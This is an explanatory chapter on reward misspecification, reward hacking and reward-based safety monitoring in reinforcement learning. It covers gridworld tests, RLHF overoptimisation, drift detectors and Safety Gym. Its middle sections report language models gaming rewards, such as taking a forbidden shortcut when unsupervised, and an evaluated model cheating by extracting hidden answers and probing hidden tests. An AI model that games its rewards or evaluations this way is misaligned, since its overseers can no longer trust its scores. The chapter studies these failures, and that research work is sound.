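Even when a single reward could express a safety requirement, the requirement has no effect until a designer includes it in the reward. If the designer overlooks a harm or penalises it too lightly, setting a minimum reward does little to prevent it. If the harm also raises the return, causing it makes the minimum easier to meet.

Suppose the warehouse robot can save time by leaving pallets in front of a fire exit. A robot that keeps the exit clear makes 8 deliveries a shift, while one that blocks it makes 9. The reward counts only deliveries and collisions, so both robots pass when α is 8. A manager who raises α to 8.5, hoping to improve safety, excludes the robot that keeps the exit clear.

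*Reward misspecification* is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want. It can take several forms:

- *Omitted side effects*: the reward has no term for the harm, as with the blocked exit.
- *Underpriced harms*: the reward includes a penalty, but the gains outweigh it, as with the fast robot's collisions.
- *Exploited measurements*: the agent raises the score without doing what the score should measure. If a scanner at the loading bay counts deliveries, a robot could carry one parcel back and forth past it all day. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

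Thresholds do worst when the agent exploits the way reward is measured. If the robot with one parcel triggers the scanner 500 times a shift, it passes every threshold that a robot could reach without exploiting the scanner, and some higher ones too.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such faults in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, nearly all of them in simulation. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information, because only one of the ten fully described its reward and the rest of the problem. Their audit consists of eight checks:

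1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for an outcome?
2. When people agree that one drive is better than another, does the better drive have the higher return?
3. How often could the car crash before staying parked had the higher expected return, and would people accept that crash rate?
4. Do trained agents have bad habits that the reward encourages?
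5. Does the reward leave out any outcome that people care about?
6. Do two terms count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers keep adjusting the reward until the agent behaved well?
8. Does the paper leave out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or what ends a run?

A bad answer to any of questions 1 to 4 means there is a fault, while a bad answer to any of questions 5 to 8 is only a warning.

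In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function favored particular ways of driving. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

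The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car moves completely into another lane, and 0.00002 if a collision damages the car as badly as possible. For a 1 km trip, Knox and colleagues estimate these returns:

| Trip | Return |
|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,003 |
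| Crashes halfway | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

With α at 500, a car that crashes on every trip passes and a parked car fails. Raising α to 900 still allows a crash on one trip in five, because a car that crashes on a share q of its trips has an expected return of 1,003 − 502q. To allow only one crash per 2,000 km, α would have to be about 1,002.75. But a car that never crashes and finishes at 54 km/h instead of 60 would then fail, because the lower speed reduces its return by 0.3 points.

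The other two rewards gave the crash a lower return than staying parked. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. It comes from solving

return when parked = p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash

for p, the share of trips that succeed.

One of these rewards came from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. It gives 1 for arriving and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every time step. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and a parked car −1, because the parked car loses points until time runs out. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores higher than parking if the car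 averages more than 0.11 km per collision.

The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a larger penalty for faster collisions. Its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints −515.71 as the return of a crash here, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to the published result.)

By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would score higher by driving than by parking. To require the drunk teenager's level of safety, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The teenager's estimated 2,000 km between crashes equals 100,000 crossings, each worth 1.8 points more than staying parked.

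Such a large penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They think the reward should define good driving and shouldn't change to suit the learner.

The exact figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. If the intersection task's time limit were 60 seconds instead of 20, as its designers set for crossings with a blocked view, the parked car would lose more points and the indifference point would fall to about 0.05 km. The crash and parking comparisons are less sensitive to these assumptions because most of the differences are hundreds of points or more.

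All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they found no blatant loopholes, since designers would have noticed an agent driving in circles and changed the reward. But a reward that works in one simulator may still fail elsewhere or after longer training.

### Visible reward and hidden performance

To find out whether an agent is exploiting its reward, researchers need a second measure that the agent doesn't receive. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built this into a set of small test environments. The agent learns from a visible reward, R, while the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function, R*, which also reflects safety. In four of the environments, the two differ as follows:

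| Environment | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | pays for reaching a goal | also deducts 5 or 10 for pushing a box where the agent can't move it back |
| Absent supervisor | pays for reaching a goal, and deducts 30 for taking a forbidden shortcut if a supervisor is present | deducts the 30 whether or not a supervisor is present |
| Boat race | pays 3 for each arrow tile that the boat enters in the right direction | counts progress around the track |
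| Tomato watering | counts tomatoes that look watered | counts tomatoes that are watered |

In the boat race, an agent can earn as much by moving back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing around the track. In the tomato environment, the agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In all four, both algorithms earned a high visible reward and performed poorly on the hidden measure.

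Leike and colleagues judge an agent by a measure it never sees, which may seem unfair. They argue that designers can rarely write down everything they want, so agents need to follow the spirit of a reward and not just the letter. They also note that an agent has a reason to overcome problems that reduce its reward, such as unfamiliar surroundings, but no reason to correct a reward that is wrong. Adding a threshold on the same reward doesn't give the agent a reason to correct it.

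Later researchers have used the same design to test language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five gridworlds and adds text versions set in ordinary work, such as moving a database. In one gridworld, an item gives 5 points of visible reward but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. The hidden measure subtracts those 5 points. The agent gets a neutral description of the item, so it has to learn from experience that the item is dangerous.

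### What training does to the gap

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) measured how the gap between visible and hidden scores changes during training. They rewrote the gridworlds as text and used the visible reward to train four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs a model several times from the same start and reinforces the runs that earn more reward than the others. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom and showed no gap between the two scores.

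With the absent supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three training runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although the budget ran out before its training had fully converged. The gap was about 15 in both cases. A model that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent would produce this gap, because the supervisor is absent half the time and the hidden penalty is 30.

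In the boat race, both models learned to move back and forth on one tile. Their visible score was about 22 and their hidden score was close to 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed around the track without any training on the task. Its visible score was 24 and its hidden score was 48. A threshold of 20 on the visible reward would pass all three models.

Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent this by giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history, and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these changes worked, and a larger bonus made the model's output incoherent. The researchers blame poor exploration, saying the models quickly find a behavior that earns reward and stop looking for alternatives.

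Poor exploration explains at most part of these failures. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe path, so a model that had explored every path would still take the shortcut. In the boat race, sailing laps earns about the same as moving back and forth, so exploration alone would do little to steer a model towards laps. The attempted fixes changed the training but left the faulty reward in place.

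The hidden measure can also be misleading. In an environment with an off-switch, the hidden score is high if the agent doesn't avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. In an island environment, smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the run early and stopped the loss of 1 point per step. The hidden measure there is the same as the reward, so drowning quickly also scored higher on it than wandering around.

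Some low scores also came from confusion about the task, since the prompts didn't state a goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22.

### Cheating in a test of a current model

A larger test of a current model had a similar problem. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

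METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

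The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A buyer who required a time horizon of at least 100 hours would reject the model under the usual scoring but accept it if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It thinks the model's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, partly because of other test results that OpenAI shared.

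The evaluation covers the finished model, so it can't show whether faulty rewards in training caused the cheating. METR also says prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The usual scoring corrects only for cheating that testers detect, and METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

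### Upper limits on a learned reward

An upper limit on a score is more useful than a lower one when the score stops reflecting quality above a certain level. This happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

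Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this without collecting large numbers of human judgements. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They could then train a policy on the proxy and measure how the gold-standard score changed.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then often declines. A common defence is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original version, as measured by the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that this penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

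For a simple example, suppose an answer with a proxy score of s has a true quality of s − s²/20:

| Proxy score | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.75 | 4.8 | 5 | 3.75 | 0 |

A lower limit of 8 on the proxy score allows training to continue to a score of 20, where the answers are worthless, while an upper limit of 10 stops training where true quality is highest.

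*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rewards that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. Each model has a point beyond which a higher score no longer helps. These points depend on how the models correlate with one another, so the designer can't set each limit separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues treat training as a constrained Markov decision process in which each proxy score has an upper limit, as a cost would. They use the Lagrange multipliers to set the weights of the reward models automatically during training. They report that this keeps each score in the range where it is a useful guide and improves the results.

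*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model. To find the limit, the method trains policies to maximise the reward model's score with no KL penalty and plots that score against the gold standard. It then trains a policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while reaching the target score. This policy therefore does not try to maximise the reward model's score.

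*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still uses lower limits, maximising one learned reward subject to minimum scores on others. This is reasonable if each minimum is below the point where that score stops reflecting quality, but a minimum above that point would force the model to overoptimise.

Setting an upper limit requires a measure of true quality, at least for a sample of answers. Moskovitz and colleagues propose a way to find the limits during a single training run, which avoids the need for repeated runs but still requires such a measure. An upper limit also doesn't help with a harm that the score leaves out. The warehouse robot that blocks the fire exit makes only one more delivery than the careful robot, so a limit that stopped it would also stop robots that make 9 deliveries without blocking the exit.

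### Repairing the reward

Designers could instead correct the reward by adding missing terms, raising penalties that are too low and closing loopholes. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to guess how to weigh one against another. Some of these figures already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million.

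Other terms are harder to define, even one as basic as progress towards a destination. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second car. Knox and colleagues leave it to future research to design a driving reward that passes all their checks.

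A designer could also let the agent learn the reward from people. Leike and colleagues say the problem would disappear if an agent could learn the hidden performance function this way. But they warn that small errors in the learned reward can still leave loopholes, and that an agent with a bucket over its head may still receive false information. Knox and colleagues add that there is no apparent way to fully check a learned reward without already knowing the true one.

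Experiments show that better reward models reduce overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, larger proxy models and more training data reduced it but did not eliminate it. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, and adds an indicator that detects overoptimisation. It reports substantial improvements across several tasks and model sizes.

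*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary, since either suggests the reward may be unreliable. In tests with grid worlds, simulated robots and three simulated human raters, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than with other methods. The comparison included CPO, a constrained algorithm. Singha argues that such algorithms can meet every safety limit and still exploit a faulty reward.

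However, the approach assumes that large errors in the reward come with large uncertainty. That is plausible for unfamiliar situations and disputed judgements, but not for a harm that everyone has overlooked. If no one has thought about the fire exit, all the raters will give the same score to a robot that blocks it, and the method will treat that score as reliable.

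## Low reward as a warning sign

A reward that leaves out some harms may still be useful as an alarm. A low score would be a reason to check on the robot, not to reject the policy outright. The alarm can go off when there is danger (a *hit*), fail to go off when there is danger (a *miss*), or go off when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*). Its usefulness depends on how often each happens.

### Fatal transitions

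*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines danger by the reward for a single step. Its aim is to let a learning system experiment on an industrial plant without damaging it. The user sets a level τ, and any step with a reward below τ is a *fatal transition*. Unlike the threshold α, which applies to a policy's average return, τ applies to each reward separately, so later gains can't make up for a fatal step.

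Hans and colleagues then grade states by whether the agent can still avoid such a step:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supercritical | no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never happen |
| Critical | some policy can guarantee it, but at least one available action might cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state |
| Safe | neither of these |

In the warehouse, a collision subtracts 100 points, so with τ at −50 every collision counts as fatal. A robot too close to a person to stop is in a supercritical state. A few metres further back, it is in a critical state because it can still brake but might also keep driving.

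Any nonzero chance of a fatal transition counts as unsafe. The method needs at least one safe policy and a safe starting state, so it couldn't be used on a robot whose wheels could slip and cause a collision at any moment.

The agent explores with the help of two tools. A *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a certain action and then switched to a *backup policy*. The backup policy leads the agent back to familiar, safe states, and the plant's existing controller can do this job if it is safe. Exploration works like this:

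1. Estimate the lowest future reward for each untried action in a familiar state.
2. Try an action only if the estimate is at least τ.
3. If the action leads to an unfamiliar state, use the backup policy to return.
4. Add the rewards from the trip to the data for the safety function, and move on to states further from the start only after trying every apparently safe action nearer to it.

If no safe controller exists, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce an unsafe one, because it maximises total reward. Hans and colleagues instead give each action the value

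Q(s, a) = the smallest, over all possible next states, of min[reward for the step, highest Q available in the next state].

This is the lowest single reward that the agent must expect if it acts as carefully as possible from then on.

### High rewards before a failure

Hans and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it alone. Humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. (It can't fall below a fifth of the fuel level.) The reward is

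4 × fuel² − [(humming − fuel/5)/5]²

and τ is −1.

Many states in this simulation have good rewards but inevitably lead to a fatal transition. Suppose that fuel is at 0.95 and humming at 4, and that the agent starts cutting fuel as fast as it can:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 12.2 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 19.6 | −12.5 |

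The reward at step 0 is more than twice the best policy's average of 1.166 per step, yet no sequence of actions can prevent a fatal transition two steps later. If the agent keeps cutting fuel, the reward eventually falls to about −198. An alarm based on the current reward would go off only at step 2, when the damage has begun. The safety function avoids this delay by estimating future rewards. The value cut-off of Massiani and colleagues similarly depends on the best return still available.

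Hans and colleagues ran the exploration once with a hand-written backup policy and once with a policy learned from 324 recorded steps. No reward fell below −1 in either run, and both runs covered much of the area the agent could explore safely. The learned backup policy was less safe, so the agent rejected more actions and explored less. Policies trained on the collected data earned rewards between 1.132 and 1.166 per step.

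The turbine suits this method because humming lowers the reward gradually, so the agent can fit a curve to mildly bad rewards and predict where the fatal ones begin. A warehouse collision gives no such warning, since the reward is normal until impact. The simulation was also small and had no randomness. García and Fernández add that trying every safe action in every state becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

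### Monitoring a trained agent

After training, the agent usually follows a fixed policy, and the concern is that its environment will change. Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed a test for this situation in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. It compares the agent's latest rewards with those from earlier episodes. If the test raises an alarm, an operator could take manual control, retrain the agent or shut it down.

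Standard tests for a falling average assume that observations are independent and equally variable, but rewards within an episode are neither. A warehouse robot that starts its shift with a weak battery will probably be slow all day, so a thousand low rewards from that shift may reflect a single cause. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, Greenberg and Mannor found that rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. Treating each episode's total reward as one observation avoids the false assumption, but it delays the alarm until the episode ends and discards information about which parts of an episode are normally steady.

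Their basic test keeps this information by giving every time step a weight. It first estimates Σ, a table of how strongly the rewards at each pair of time steps vary together, from the earlier episodes. It then computes

score = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X is the list of recent rewards and **1** is a list of ones, and raises an alarm if the score is too low. Steps with noisy rewards get small weights, and steps whose rewards mostly repeat one another share their weight.

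Suppose that morning and afternoon rewards in the warehouse are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and that a fault lowers both by 1. The day's total falls by 2, which is only about 0.2 standard deviations, since its standard deviation is about 10. The test gives the morning a weight of 1 and the afternoon a weight of 0.01. The weighted score falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. A test on the plain total would need about 25 times as many days to detect the fault as well as the weighted test does.

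Greenberg and Mannor prove that if rewards follow a normal distribution and a fault lowers all of them equally, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the fault than theirs. For faults that affect only part of an episode, a second version of the test adds up only the lowest 90% of the weighted deviations.

Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. One way to control this is to draw whole episodes at random from past data, string them together and run the monitor on thousands of steps of this artificial history. This is repeated many times, and the alarm threshold is set so that only 5% of the histories trigger an alarm. Sampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one.

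In the experiments, the 5% limit covered 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. At 5% per 50 episodes, a monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 episodes. That is nearly three years for a robot whose episodes are daily shifts, but only about 17 hours for a machine whose episodes last a minute.

### What the monitor detected

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents in three simulations: HalfCheetah, a walking humanoid, and a pendulum that the agent must keep upright. They then changed the simulations, for example by altering gravity, the length of the pendulum or the penalty for using force, and ran each monitor 100 times per change. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5%. The new tests detected every increase in the force penalty, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests often missed it. On the pendulum, a test of the average reward failed to detect the change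 even when this penalty tripled.

The standard tests sometimes performed worse with more data. In HalfCheetah, rewards are noisier later in an episode, so in some cases these tests did better with the first 100 steps than with all 1,000, or even with ten full episodes.

The average can also move in the wrong direction. Shortening the pendulum raised the average reward even though rewards fell at some normally steady steps, and the weighted tests detected the change. Lengthening the pendulum caused a problem for the weighted tests instead, because some rewards fell while those with the largest weights rose slightly. The most reliable monitor therefore ran three tests, including the plain average, and raised an alarm if any of them detected a problem.

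These experiments measured how well the tests detect lower rewards, not how well they detect danger. Raising the penalty for force lowers the score without changing how the simulated robot moves, so an operator looking for danger would count every detection of this change as a false alarm.

The monitor also needs a record of earlier episodes, all from a period when the robot was working properly. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, though 300 were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah. At one shift a day, collecting even 300 would take most of a year.

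### Newer drift detectors

Later research often treats deterioration as one case of *drift*, a change in the process that produces the data. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) describes early methods as looking for anomalies in rewards or in the agent's prediction errors, while other methods track uncertainty or behaviour. Drift has more possible causes in language models, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, the model, the tools it uses, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests.

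Fast detection usually means more false alarms. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents to work together and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. One agent sees which colour is the target and sends a message, and the other has to move to the matching landmark. Their detector, PPR, averages returns over eight episodes, measures how sharply that average is changing, and tests whether recent changes look unusual. These are the averages over three runs after they changed the reward:

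| Detector | Episodes until the first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run; two missed it) | 0 | 0 |

The detector on smoothed returns alarmed about once every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so although it appears to be the fastest, an alarm within 104 episodes of the change is no evidence that it detected the change. PPR alarmed about once every 1,900 episodes before the change, so its delay of 251 episodes is much less likely to be due to chance, although three runs are a small sample. PPR doesn't distinguish a fall in returns from a rise.

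In a second test, the researchers changed the landmarks' colours, which made the agents' learned signals unreliable. This affected the average return only slightly. PPR took about 262 episodes to raise an alarm, and the detector on raw returns again missed the change in two of three runs.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't ensure that a detector will work on real data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested detectors designed to limit false alarms. On data from real forecasting systems, they alarmed in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper also found that the automatic response to alarms caused the damage. It recommends reporting how often a detector alarms on data known to be clean.

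An alarm for low scores can't detect a failure during which scores rise. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied language models whose accuracy fell as their earlier dialogue accumulated. A deployed system can't measure its own accuracy, so the researchers checked whether automatic quality scores would reveal the problem. The scores rose because the failing models' replies became more alike and each still read coherently. For GPT-4o-mini, a typical comparison between one score before the change and the same score at the end gave a Cliff's δ of +0.46, which means the later value was higher in 73% of pairs if there were no ties.

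### How often a low score means danger

Even an alarm with good error rates can be wrong most of the time if danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of episodes are dangerous, that 90% of the dangerous ones score low, and that 5% of the harmless ones do too. Out of 10,000 episodes:

| | Low score | Normal score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

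Only 90 of the 585 low scores, or about 15%, come from dangerous episodes. If dangerous episodes were ten times rarer, the figure would be below 2%. The manager would have to reduce false alarms from 5% of harmless episodes to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct at the original rate of danger.

A lower cut-off reduces false alarms, but it can make the alarm less useful. In the warehouse, a cut-off of −50 per shift would produce almost no false alarms, because only a collision reduces the reward that far, but the alarm would also never go off before a collision.

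Another option is to require several detectors to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) flags drift only when three different detectors find it, on the grounds that false alarms disrupt training and a short delay is tolerable. If each detector had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, about 98% of joint alarms would be correct, but the system would miss 27% of dangerous episodes instead of 10%. Detectors that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

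The error rates themselves depend on what makes rewards fall. Many causes are harmless:

- *Exploration*: the agent tries an unfamiliar action that turns out to be useless.
- *Sparse rewards*: if the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, most early episodes score 0.
- *Harder tasks*: before a holiday the aisles are crowded, so the robot slows down and makes fewer deliveries.
- *Noise*: a few slow lifts or missing parcels spoil an ordinary shift.

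In the crowded warehouse, the robot scores low because it is being careful. A manager who responded by making it drive faster would create the danger the alarm was meant to detect. A false-alarm rate measured in a quiet month would also be wrong for the holiday season.

Danger can also leave the reward normal or high:

- *Delayed harm*: the turbine earns 3.0 when failure is already unavoidable.
- *Unrecorded harm*: the reward has no term for a blocked fire exit or for a near miss.
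- *Offset harm*: extra deliveries make up for the points lost on scraped shelves.

An alarm that triggers on low reward misses an agent that cheats to raise its score, because the cheating keeps its reward high. Such an alarm can therefore catch 90% of the dangers its designers tested and still miss most of those they didn't think of.

### Learning about danger too late

An agent that learns what is dangerous only from its rewards has to experience the danger first. García and Fernández point out that an agent using Geibel and Wysotzki's method for estimating the risk of reaching an error state has to enter error states repeatedly, for example by crashing a helicopter, before its estimates are good enough to avoid them. They object similarly to methods that use a learned measure of risk to guide exploration, because the measure is unreliable in the early steps, when the agent most needs it.

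The fast warehouse robot collides in 2% of shifts, so observing ten collisions would take about 500 shifts. Even then, an estimate of its collision rate would typically be off by about a third. If a single collision can destroy the robot or kill someone, there won't be more collisions to learn from.

García and Fernández conclude that an agent can't completely avoid disasters in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge. Hans and colleagues supply some of this knowledge through the backup policy and the safe starting state. A teacher's demonstrations can also help, although the agent may later reach states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

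In their earlier work, García and Fernández used unfamiliarity instead of low reward as the warning sign. Their agent compares its current state with states it has already visited safely, and asks a teacher for help if the nearest one is too far away. It can do this without first having an accident. They later found that a fixed distance threshold could trigger the request too late, so a newer version makes the agent more likely to follow the teacher as the distance grows. Because unfamiliar states are often harmless, this approach prevents some accidents but also leads to some unnecessary requests.

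### Why low reward is still worth watching

Monitoring reward takes little work or compute if the system still records it after training. Greenberg and Mannor's test works without a model of the environment, access to the policy or changes to the agent. Once the alarm level was set, running six different tests on thousands of episodes took a total of ten minutes on one processor core.

Low reward can also reveal faults that nobody listed in advance. The same test detected changes in gravity and in the penalty for using force without information about either. A worn wheel, a badly placed shelf and a faulty software update could all reduce the warehouse robot's deliveries, so one monitor could detect all three. A detector built to recognise worn wheels would miss the other two. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) takes the more specific approach and tests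 whether a learned safety condition still holds. Its alarm can trigger a prepared intervention but covers only what the condition describes.

A weak alarm can still be a good way to choose which episodes to inspect. In the base-rate example, checking the 585 low-scoring episodes, about 6% of the total, would find 90% of the dangerous ones. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, about 77% of the episodes that failed both would be dangerous.

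Some responses to low reward are minor enough that many false alarms are acceptable. García and Fernández describe a 2011 method by Walsh and colleagues in which a teacher looks at the agent's return after each episode. If the return is too low, the teacher demonstrates the task from the same starting point, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary lesson.

Stopping the robot gives up more reward, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a low score early in a shift means a 15% chance of a collision later that day, and a collision subtracts 100 points. Continuing then has an expected loss of 15 points, while stopping gives up at most the 8 deliveries that the careful robot would make. The manager should stop the robot even though 85% of such alarms are false. If the chance of a collision after an alarm were 2%, the expected loss would be only 2 points, and a brief inspection would make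 more sense than losing the shift.

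## Measuring harm separately from reward

The main alternative to a reward threshold is to measure harm with a separate cost signal and apply the limit to that cost. The reward then measures only the task. For example, the cost signal can count collisions, so nobody has to infer them from a low return.

### The argument for a separate signal

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) starts from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A designer who has only one reward must express this as a penalty, but can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent behaves unsafely if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A penalty that leads to a safe final policy also doesn't ensure that the policies tried during training are safe.

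They explicitly reject reward thresholds, arguing that requiring a return "above a minimum value" confuses how well the agent does the task with how safe it is. They object to limits on the variance of the return for the same reason.

OpenAI's announcement of its *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car. A designer who uses a single reward chooses the penalty for each collision, while one who sets a cost limit chooses an acceptable collision rate and lets training find the penalty.

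Critics reply that a designer who gets the reward wrong can get the cost wrong too, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that any method for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. They conjecture that costs will carry over better between tasks, since a cost for hitting a person applies whichever product is being assembled, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

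The critics are partly right, because a cost that counts only harm removes two weaknesses of a reward threshold. The parked robot has a cost of 0, and no number of deliveries cancels a collision. But a cost that counts only collisions doesn't count a blocked fire exit, and a limit on the average cost still allows a disaster if it is rare enough.

### Results from Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space. The benchmark has 18 environments with unsafe elements, and the layout changes at the start of every episode. The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues allowed an average total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

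They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrange multiplier, and also tested CPO. These are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1:

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the cost limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
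| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The agents with the highest returns also did the most damage, so the wrong agents would have passed a threshold on return. Of the two accounts of this benchmark given earlier, the results show that Massiani and colleagues' is correct. Penalties kept costs down better than CPO did, although the penalties were adjusted rather than fixed. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's higher costs to approximation errors, and warn that they tuned all the algorithms by hand.

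The multiplier reduced each algorithm's return by at least two thirds. A four-legged robot called Doggo learned to walk well without a limit, but under one it was close to safe and achieved almost nothing, like the parked warehouse robot.

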